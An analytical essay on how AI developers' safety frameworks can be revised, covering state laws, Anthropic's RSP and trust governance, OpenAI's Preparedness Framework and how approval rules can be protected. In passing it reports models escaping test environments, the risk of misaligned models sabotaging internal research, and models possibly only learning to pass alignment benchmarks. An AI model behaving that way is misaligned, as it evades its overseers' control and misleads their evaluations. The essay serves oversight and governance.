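The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification" to it, they must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

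A company can therefore start using a weaker rule up to a month before it tells anyone. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification", so the company also makes the first judgment about whether it has to tell anyone. Anthropic's promise to publish every new version by its effective date is stricter on both points.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A dishonest justification could therefore break the law, but an honest one with little substance probably would not.

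New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must review their frameworks annually and republish them, with a justification, after material changes. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a 30-day deadline in a then-proposed amendment. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed that amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies have no duty under it until then. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

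Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, illustrates such a framework. In it, the company assesses its framework at least once a year, keeps a changelog, and publishes summaries where necessary. The public may therefore see only a summary of a revision that regulators see in full. Signing the Code is also voluntary. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

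### Why a legal duty is harder to drop

Anthropic's board can, at a single meeting and after consulting the LTBT, delete the company's promise to publish changes. A company that wanted to remove the duty in SB 53 would have to persuade both houses of the legislature and the governor to repeal it, or get the federal government to override the state. It would have to do most of this in public, where its rivals, critics and employees could argue against it.

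Legal duties also have an enforcer outside the company. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report violations. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York lawmakers cut the maximum penalty for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. For the smallest developer that SB 53 covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A fine that small won't deter developers, but they might still avoid hiding a revision if it could lead to a public lawsuit.

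SB 53 might help to enforce an unamendable clause, because it lets the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." If a framework forbade the company to remove its disclosure clause and the company removed it anyway, the attorney general could argue that the removal itself violated the framework. The company would reply that only the current version counts, and it might win, since nobody has tested the point and Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Still, the argument could let an outsider sue to enforce the permanent core, which no outsider could otherwise do.

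This works only if the disclosure clause is in a document that the law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI address their legal duties in documents separate from their main safety frameworks. The California Legislature defined a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also counts. A drafter should put the clause in both documents rather than rely on that.

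SB 53 may not last, either. It does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a US Department of Justice litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws. California may also add requirements. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on placing auditors inside AI companies. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect how other places govern AI. A permanent clause in a company's own policy is therefore useful because it would remain in force if SB 53 no longer applied, and it can require the redlines and advance notice that SB 53 leaves out.

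### A disclosed reduction in openness

A company can fully comply with a duty to publish and explain changes while becoming less open. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff with regular security clearance. In version 3.4 of its RSP, it promised instead to share them with at least 200 employees and to give other staff with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. Anthropic published the change, marked it in a redline and explained that some information was both important to its risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on recent changes to the RSP, including changes to redactions.

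The reason is good, because a secret known to thousands of people is likely to leak. But the change weakens a check that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The policy notes that employees who have seen the full report can complain if they think the public version leaves out that much. After July, fewer people may be able to compare the two versions.

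The promise will also weaken as Anthropic grows, because 200 people are 5% of a company of 4,000 but only 2.5% of a company of 8,000. The policy sets no rule for choosing them, so executives could meet the minimum by picking the employees least likely to complain. A better clause would give access to a percentage of staff, or to everyone who works on safety.

Version 3.4 reduced the internal access that Anthropic had previously promised, but it also required the company to disclose each redaction in the public report. Anthropic said its previous report already met this standard, so the new requirement put an existing practice into writing.

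Making the old access rule unamendable would have been a mistake, since Anthropic may have had to choose between leaking secrets and leaving them out of the report. Companies should be able to revise their rules about who sees what internally, perhaps through a more demanding process. The permanent duty should be to tell employees and the public when such a rule changes.

### Does anyone react?

The strongest objection to making this duty permanent is that disclosure has not stopped companies from weakening their frameworks. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after announcing the change and explaining it at length. A company can also give reasons that tell readers nothing, such as "we have updated this section to reflect our current thinking". Moses complains that California's transparency rules rely mostly on disclosures written by the developers themselves, and wants the state to require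 more independent evaluation.

Defenders of disclosure reply that it lets other people act. Dario Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy depends on this. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic should face the same pressure when it abandons a practice, but only if recruits hear about it.

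There is some direct evidence that readers can change a framework. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic reworded both within six weeks. GovAI could compare the new policy with the old one in detail because Anthropic had published both. The rewording made the policy clearer but did not restore the promise Anthropic had removed.

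So disclosure seems to help correct mistakes more than it helps reverse decisions. It may also deter executives from weakening a framework in some ways they would be embarrassed to explain, although outsiders would never see the changes that were deterred. These benefits justify such a light duty, but disclosure alone is not enough, so the pause and the safeguards need clauses of their own.

To make empty reasons harder to write, the duty could require a company to do four things for every commitment it weakens or removes:

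- quote the old wording
- describe a situation in which the old rule would have required something that the new one does not
- say what the company has learned, or what has changed, since it adopted the old rule
- name whatever replaces the commitment, or state that nothing does

A company could still answer these questions badly, but outsiders can easily see when it hasn't answered them at all. Under SB 53, a false answer would also be riskier for the company than a vague one.

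### Notice before a change takes effect

Neither Anthropic's policy nor SB 53 requires advance notice of changes, which is probably the most valuable requirement to add. Readers who found the unclear passages in version 3.0 were commenting on a policy already in force. With 30 days' notice, Anthropic could have fixed the wording before anyone had to follow it, and employees who objected to a deletion could have argued against it while the old promise still applied. A permanent core should require companies to tell the public at least 30 days before a change takes effect, whereas SB 53 lets them do so up to 30 days afterward.

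Requiring advance notice of changes would very rarely delay urgent safety measures, because most rules in a framework set a minimum. A company that wants stronger safeguards can install them today and update the document next month. The drafter therefore doesn't need an exception for changes that strengthen the policy, and including one would lead to arguments about which changes qualify.

Having to follow an old rule while waiting to change it could occasionally do harm. If Anthropic had found a spy among its staff while it still had to share full Risk Reports with everyone who had regular clearance, it could not sensibly have waited 30 days to stop sharing them. An emergency exception could let the company suspend a rule immediately if it announced the suspension the same day and explained it as fully as security allowed. The suspension would end after 30 days unless the company had changed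 the rule in the ordinary way by then. The company could not suspend the disclosure duty itself or renew a suspension on the same grounds.

The duty also needs an exception for sensitive details. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. A permanent clause could copy this rule but leave out the exception for trade secrets, because a company should rarely need to hide what it has promised, even if it may need to hide how a safeguard works.

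With these exceptions, all five parts of the duty can be permanent, as long as the clause specifies what readers must be able to find out and leaves the format open. For example, it should guarantee that readers can identify every commitment the company has weakened or removed, whether from a redline, a table or some better tool. The company should be free to lengthen the notice period but not to shorten it.

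## Making the approval of changes permanent

A company that gives 30 days' notice of a change can still go ahead even if people object. An approval rule is stronger because it lets somebody block the change. How much protection it gives depends on who can block changes, and on whether the company can drop the rule as easily as anything else in the framework.

### Who may change each framework

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The board has to consult the trust but doesn't have to follow its advice. Version 3.4 doesn't require a larger majority to change any part of the policy, guarantee the trust a minimum time to respond, or require Anthropic to publish what the trust said.

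The chief executive may also be able to cast the deciding vote on his own proposals. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), published under a pseudonym, describes the charter as it stood in early October, before the company sold shares to the public. The board had seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, preferred shareholders had elected one director, and the trust was entitled to fill the other four seats, one of which was vacant. If the six sitting directors split evenly, the chief executive broke the tie. A revision he proposed could therefore have passed even if all three of the trust's directors voted against it.

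Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not require its board to approve changes to its safety framework. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can look into these decisions, but a change stands unless the board reverses it.

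The committee has more power over model releases. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it. So the committee could stop a model that a weakened framework permits, although the framework can be weakened without its approval. The staff who assess these risks report to management. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), a company spokesperson said that the research leaders on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain.

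Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a rule on who must approve changes to its Frontier Safety Framework. In the February 2025 version, it named internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, to review plans for dealing with dangerous models, but gave no role to the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

### Repealing the rule first

Suppose a seven-member board adopts a rule that weakening the pause promise takes six votes. Four directors want to weaken it. They can't do so directly, but without breaking any rule they can use an ordinary majority to change "six" to "four", and then weaken the promise with the same four votes.

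The real hurdle is therefore the smaller of two numbers, the votes needed to change the promise and the votes needed to change the rule that protects it:

min(6, 4) = 4

A drafter could add a second rule to protect the rule that protects the commitment, but the directors would then repeal the second rule first. The drafter would have to keep adding rules unless one of them also covered changes to itself.

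Anthropic's board can currently amend the company's policy after only consulting the trust, and could use this to remove powers the policy gives the trust. The strongest of these is the power to refuse a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks other developers create. If the trustees were about to refuse a report, the board could delete their right to do so, publish the new version the same day, and leave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trustees could then remove the directors they had elected, but the model might already be on sale.

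The House of Commons once used a similar method. The Parliament Act 1911 let it pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords after a delay of about two years. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to pass a second Parliament Act, which cut the delay to one year. Hunters later challenged a ban on fox hunting that the Commons had passed under the shorter delay, and in 2005 Britain's highest court upheld both the 1949 Act and the ban.

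The 1911 Act doesn't let the Commons extend its own term beyond five years without the Lords. The same case raised the harder question of whether the Commons could first remove that restriction, also without the Lords, and then extend its term. Most of the judges who discussed this thought it couldn't, but Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought it could. The Act could have settled this with one sentence saying whether the restriction itself could be removed without the Lords.

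There is also an old puzzle about whether an amendment rule can amend itself at all. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross considered section 88 of Denmark's constitution, which requires two votes of parliament with an election in between, followed by a referendum. Suppose the Danes followed this procedure to replace it with an easier one. The new rule would get its authority from the old one while permitting what the old one forbids. Ross objected that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contradict its premises.

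He solved this by assuming a deeper, unamendable rule under which people must obey the authority set up by section 88 until it names a successor, and then obey the successor. Others, including H. L. A. Hart, saw no contradiction, since the old and new rules apply at different times. Legislatures do amend their amendment clauses, and people accept the results. So a drafter can't count on logic to stop a board from repealing its own approval rule, and has to write in an explicit protection.

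In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company whose charter requires a larger vote than the law does can change that requirement only by the same larger vote, even if the charter doesn't say so. No such law covers safety policies, so a policy's approval rule has to cover changes to itself, changes to the definitions it depends on, and any new document that replaces the policy.

### Where to put the rule

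Even if a rule requiring approval for changes also applies to changes to itself, a board with general authority over company policies can still abandon the whole document that contains it. No outsider has a clear right to object.

| Where the rule is | Who can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Usually the board or management | Possibly the state, if a statute requires the company to follow its policy |
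| Corporate charter | The board and shareholders together, plus any class of shares whose powers would suffer | Shareholders, in court |
| Trust agreement | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names |
| Contract | Both parties, if they agree | The other party |
| Statute | The legislature | The state |

#### The charter

How tightly a charter binds a company depends on its wording. When Google went public in 2004, it put "Don't Be Evil" in its investor prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Anthropic's public-benefit purpose has legal force because it is in the company's charter, but experts told Ortutay that the company still has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. A charter clause about safety would need to be much more specific, for example by listing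 decisions that require the trust's consent.

The company's owners can also change its charter. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

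Therefore, neither the executives alone nor the directors alone could remove a charter clause that had no extra protection. But the board and the founders together probably could, and the founders include Anthropic's chief executive and its president, who chairs the board.

#### The trust

The trust holds a different share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no financial return and never expires. The trustees can also advise the company, but otherwise they have little direct authority. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing expressly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

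People have disputed for years whether anyone can override the trustees. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expected most changes to the trust to need the trustees' agreement. But because the trust was an experiment, the company added "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without that agreement. The required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained power. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* replied that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was because the company had not published the details.

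By October 2026, the charter itself had no provision for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust had to be in the trust agreement.

Anthropic then filed that agreement along with its plans to sell shares. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold a separate class of shares that votes only on certain matters.

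This is a real obstacle, because the founders would have to persuade people who may have joined the company for its safety promises. But many of those people also own ordinary shares, and would lose money if a safety rule delayed a valuable model. Their votes would therefore protect the trust best when its decisions cost them little.

Enforcing the agreement is harder still for outsiders. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so the agreement has to specify who may sue. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the voting trustees, the company and the founders' company may sue. Outside shareholders may sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the case.

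Few investors will hold the 10% of shares needed to sue under the agreement. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million shares, and 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders together own only about a tenth of it. Non-voting shares are left out of the total when the 10% is calculated, which lowers the threshold somewhat. Members of the public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, cannot sue under the agreement.

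#### Contracts and statutes

A contract gives the power to enforce a commitment to someone with a reason to use it. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI should negotiate notice when promised protections materially change, a right to have problems fixed, and an exit where feasible. A large customer with these rights could make a weakened framework expensive for the developer as soon as it took effect. But the customer could also give up the rights for a discount, and it might not care about risks that fall on everyone else. A nonprofit or a public body would be a better party to a contract about the permanent core, because it is harder to pay off.

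A statute is the most secure of the five, though legislators are unlikely to write a particular company's approval rule into law.

For Anthropic, the best place for the rule is probably among the powers attached to the trust's share. Investors often hold shares that let them veto mergers or new issues of stock, and the trust's share could include a similar veto over changes to a permanent core. Under Delaware law, the holders of a class of shares get a separate vote on any charter amendment that would damage that class's powers, so the trust could block an attempt to delete its veto. The veto should also cover mergers, since a company can sometimes escape its charter by merging into a company with a different one.

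### How much approval has protected so far

In February 2026 Anthropic's board approved the rewrite that removed the general promise to pause. The approval rule was the same as in version 2.2, under which the board decides after consulting the trust. Because the rule requires only that the directors agree with management, it allowed them to remove the promise whether it was worth keeping or, as the company argued, a mistake.

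Directors will often agree with executives, since executives choose the proposals, supply most of the information and sit on the board. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The rewrite was not quite that test, because no model was being held back for lack of safeguards. But it does show that the board will approve a very large change when executives argue well for it.

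Anthropic expanded the trust's role in version 3.2, two months after the rewrite. It let the trustees demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and it promised them regular briefings. The trustees can also declare that the company has cut too much from the public version of a report, which triggers an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model. These powers help the trustees stay informed, but don't let them stop a revision of the policy.

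Their one veto under the policy covers Risk Reports in which the argument about rivals plays "a major role". The veto addresses a temptation to rely on that argument, since a company can nearly always point to a careless competitor. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign off the report, so they are the first to judge how large a role the argument plays. If they conclude that the risk is acceptable whatever rivals do, they can approve the report themselves. Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for this as the overseer of the policy's implementation, but is also one of the two people whose decision the veto is meant to check.

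When there is an outside review, Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so the trustees could vote before they have read the review. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished first and may require this later. It should require this, because the trustees need the review most when they are deciding whether to use their veto.

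### Board, trust or outside reviewer

The board should keep its role in ordinary revisions, where speed and detailed knowledge matter most, because it can act within days and knows more about the company than any outsider. It should not have the final say over the permanent core, since the core exists to restrain decisions the board might make under pressure.

Anthropic's trustees have less to gain from a launch. They hold no equity in the company, and Anthropic (2026) described them as independent of its management and investors when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them. Of the other three, one runs a global health organisation, one runs a national security think tank and one teaches physics at Harvard. The fifth seat was vacant in late October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees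 could easily recognise an attempt to delete a company's disclosure duty, but would struggle to tell whether a new threshold for automated research was weaker than the old one.

Outside reviewers can supply that expertise. Anthropic also lets them publish criticism of its conduct as long as they keep its secrets. But they can't block anything, so a company could publish a review condemning a policy change and still make the change.

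The two bodies would work better together. A reviewer would report on a proposed change to the core, and the trust would then decide, with a deadline for each. In the earlier formula, the veto raises b, the share of bad changes blocked, and the review lowers g, the share of good changes blocked by mistake. If the trust approves everything, b and g are both zero and the process only adds delay.

A serious objection to giving trustees a veto that nobody can remove is that they might be wrong, or come under the influence of a government, a donor or the company itself. This risk makes the founders' and employees' power to overrule the trust look sensible, even though that power also weakens the protection. Limiting the veto to the core and the approval rule reduces the danger, since the trustees couldn't delay a new test or a better classifier. They also couldn't block a stricter policy if the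 veto covered only changes that remove or weaken those provisions.

The trust might also disappear, through a merger, a court ruling or a slow failure to fill its seats. Nobody could then apply a permanent clause that named the LTBT. Ross's deeper rule suggests that the clause should instead require the consent of a body independent of management, name the trust as the first such body, and let only the current body approve its successor. The requirement of independent consent can then be permanent even if the body that gives it changes. Board approval of ordinary revisions doesn't need to be permanent, because it protects too little.

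### Who decides whether a change touches the core

An approval rule applies only if someone decides that a change falls under it. A company could call a weakening a clarification and send it through the ordinary procedure, or it could reinterpret the text without changing it. Critics accused OpenAI of such a reinterpretation in February 2026.

That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. These are protections in case the model pursued goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but later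 in the report it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI said in its defence that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability could also work autonomously over long periods. That condition is reasonable, since a misaligned model can do more damage if it can pursue a plan for days. But OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so it was relying on the absence of a capability it couldn't properly measure. Six months later it was more cautious with Astra, and acted because it could not rule out the Critical level.

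Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the language was not ambiguous. Both often criticize OpenAI, and the Midas Project was making an accusation, so none of them could act as a neutral judge. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released. California's attorney general could take the dispute to court, but probably only after people had been using the model for months.

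Precise wording would reduce these disputes but not end them. In August 2025 xAI adopted a precise limit, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding.

Anthropic once faced this kind of question about its own approval rule. In 2024 it replaced the autonomy tests listed in its policy with ones it thought better. It later admitted that an ambiguity in the policy "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", which would have needed the board's approval. The new tests may well have been better, but the company alone decided that it had not needed approval, and the public found out afterwards. Under today's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer could rule that their own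 proposal does not change the core.

Companies accept outside judges when a partner's interests depend on the decision. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence, because commercial rights depended on that declaration. Gallagher uses accounting as a comparison, where a nonprofit board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so that companies don't write the rules for their own audits.

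A permanent core needs a small version of this. The trust, rather than the company, would appoint an outside panel, which could rule within perhaps two weeks on whether a revision weakens the core. Employees and trustees, as well as the company, should be able to ask for a ruling, because executives who want to avoid the approval rule will not ask. The panel should also be able to rule on new interpretations of existing clauses, or companies would reinterpret their frameworks instead of amending them.

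For cases of real doubt, the panel would need a rule, and it could borrow one from contract law, where courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or openly amend the framework to limit them to autonomous models. But a company that expects strict readings may promise less, which is a good reason to apply the rule only to the core, where the clauses are few enough to draft carefully.

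## Keeping thresholds, tests and safeguards open to revision

Most revisions should not go to that outside panel, because most of a framework should not be part of the core. By October 2024, thirteen months after publishing its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had replaced many of the policy's numbers and tests. Some had been guesses, and others had proved impossible to apply.

### Rules that Anthropic outgrew

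The table lists six of these changes, with reasons taken from Anthropic's change log. All but the last date from October 2024.

| Feature | Old rule | What the company learned | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | Every three months, and whenever effective compute grew fourfold | Staff were running frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones | After six months of improvements made since pretraining, or fourfold growth |
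| Safety buffer | Raise the alarm while a model is still sixfold short of danger | Its methods couldn't predict such a margin | Informal estimates of how scaling and research will change results |
| Effort in testing | Spend 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities | Specific methods go out of date | Match the effort a real attacker would make |
| Autonomous replication | Stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without people | Early levels of this ability did not call for ASL-3 | A checkpoint that leads to more testing and faster preparation |
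| Choice of tests | Named in advance | The best tests kept changing, and fixed ones could miss new risks | An argument that the model is far enough from the threshold |
| Advanced weapons | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes (March 2025) | The wording did not track the threat closely enough | Ability to replace a scarce specialist (May 2026) |

The sixfold buffer failed because nobody knew how to measure it. Staff would have had to test a model and then predict how a model trained with six times as much effective compute would perform. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it couldn't make such predictions confidently and had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought this posed little risk while models were improving smoothly, but that it might need real predictions later. If the buffer had been permanent, the company would have had to stop training or publish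 forecasts it didn't believe. Anthropic dropped the number because the science was immature, but it hasn't promised to restore one when the science improves.

The tests for autonomy were placeholders for a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Freezing the benchmark and leaving the tests open to revision would not have worked for long either. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by that summer, meaning that models scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

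Later events cast the most doubt on the change to the autonomous-replication trigger. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the trigger in 2023 to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It was probably right that the models of 2024 didn't need ASL-3 safeguards against autonomous replication. But the same rewrite also narrowed the policy's scope. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the old policy had covered containment, which includes stopping a model from copying its own weights out of the company, while the new one covered only security. The old policy had, however, required little containment at ASL-3. By the summer of 2026, several companies' models had escaped their test environments. This isn't the same as copying their own weights, but it is close enough to suggest that new evidence can make a revision outdated, as it can the original rule.

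The weapons threshold is hard to classify as stricter or looser. A model that doubled the output of a state's weapons chemists, without filling in for any specialist they lacked, might have crossed the 2025 line but not the 2026 one. A model that filled in for a missing specialist in a privately funded group would cross the 2026 line, though perhaps not the 2025 one. In the new wording, Anthropic compares a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023, and other drafters should do the same. If each model were compared with the one before, many small increases in help could together enable a team to build a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold.

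### Adding and dropping categories of risk

In December 2023 OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. The next year OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the problem through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also said it would track a danger only if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible.

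OpenAI removed persuasion, the category in which its model had scored highest, and with it the commitment to hold back a model that scored High. The rules it relies on instead have no such threshold. There is still a decent argument for the removal, because persuasion usually does its harm gradually and a framework built on thresholds is better suited to sudden disasters.

A company that drops a category also has less reason to keep measuring the danger, so it may never find out that dropping it was a mistake. A remedy that takes little effort is to keep running the old tests for a year or two and publish the results.

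Anthropic has both added and removed categories of danger. Its current policy treats misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as a separate danger, which covers some of the risks the old autonomy trigger was meant to address. A permanent list could allow additions like this one. Removals are harder to allow, but some are sensible, because testing for a danger that no model can cause takes staff time away from testing for other dangers.

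### Why nobody can fix the numbers yet

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices build weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company, which was still waiting for the results of its laboratory trial, had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. He called this a "grey zone", in which a company can no longer argue well that risks are low but can't yet make a broadly convincing case that they are high, and he expected to be in it for a long time. A company that made a threshold unamendable during that time would be guessing where to set it.

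Outside reviewers have had similar trouble. In May, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then examined the August report's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

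That review was fairly light, as the researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their reasoning still matters to anyone considering making a rule unamendable, since a finding that risk is low because models are weak holds only until someone trains a stronger model.

METR had far more access for its next review, published in November, but this did not settle the matter. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also by METR, explains that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted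 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't easily form their own view.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit claims about losing control of AI. She calls the science "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

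Uncertainty about how high the risk is gives a good reason to make companies justify a looser rule before they adopt it, but a weak reason to freeze every existing protection, because the strictest-looking rule isn't always the safest. Anthropic's three-month testing interval was stricter than its replacement and, by the company's account, led to worse tests.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

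On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy about whom its ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version, 2.2, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard still covered employees without even temporary access to systems that process the model's weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

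Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from jailbreaks than from theft. It also wrote that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they added little risk. The dangers it associated with automated research mostly involved a model sabotaging work inside the company, and didn't depend on anyone stealing weights.

A critic would first object that the company narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, when the temptation to do so was strongest. Outsiders also can't check how many employees had access to the relevant systems. And a theft may do more lasting damage than a jailbreak, since a company can patch a jailbreak but can't recall stolen weights.

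According to Karnofsky's later account, staff had disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought even skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard had never required this. Such confusion is a good reason to clarify a rule. But if the company also changed the rule because it couldn't have met it in time, it should have said so in the change log, which contains only the argument about the threat.

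Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, developers guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. So even if the exclusion was right in 2025, it should not be permanent.

### Telling an adjustment from a weakening

The simplest rule is that a replacement must protect at least as well as what it replaces. For known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic already promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time" while leaving itself free to change the specifics. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose. Staff can check this by attacking the old and new classifiers with the same jailbreaks and counting how many succeed.

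This is much harder when there is no common test, such as when a company replaces a security control with better monitoring. A company can also break the rule without noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, and it revised its estimate of the weapons risk as a result (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

When the old and new rules have no common test, a company can compare the risk before and after the change in writing. Anthropic must discuss noteworthy changes to its safeguards in its Risk Reports, including how they affect overall risk, and must make "a strong attempt" to keep lasting changes from raising that risk significantly. Karnofsky has seen this kind of duty affect decisions. When colleagues considered changing how the classifiers worked, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in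 the next update. Anthropic's duty applies to safeguards in use, but a drafter could extend it to thresholds, tests and intervals.

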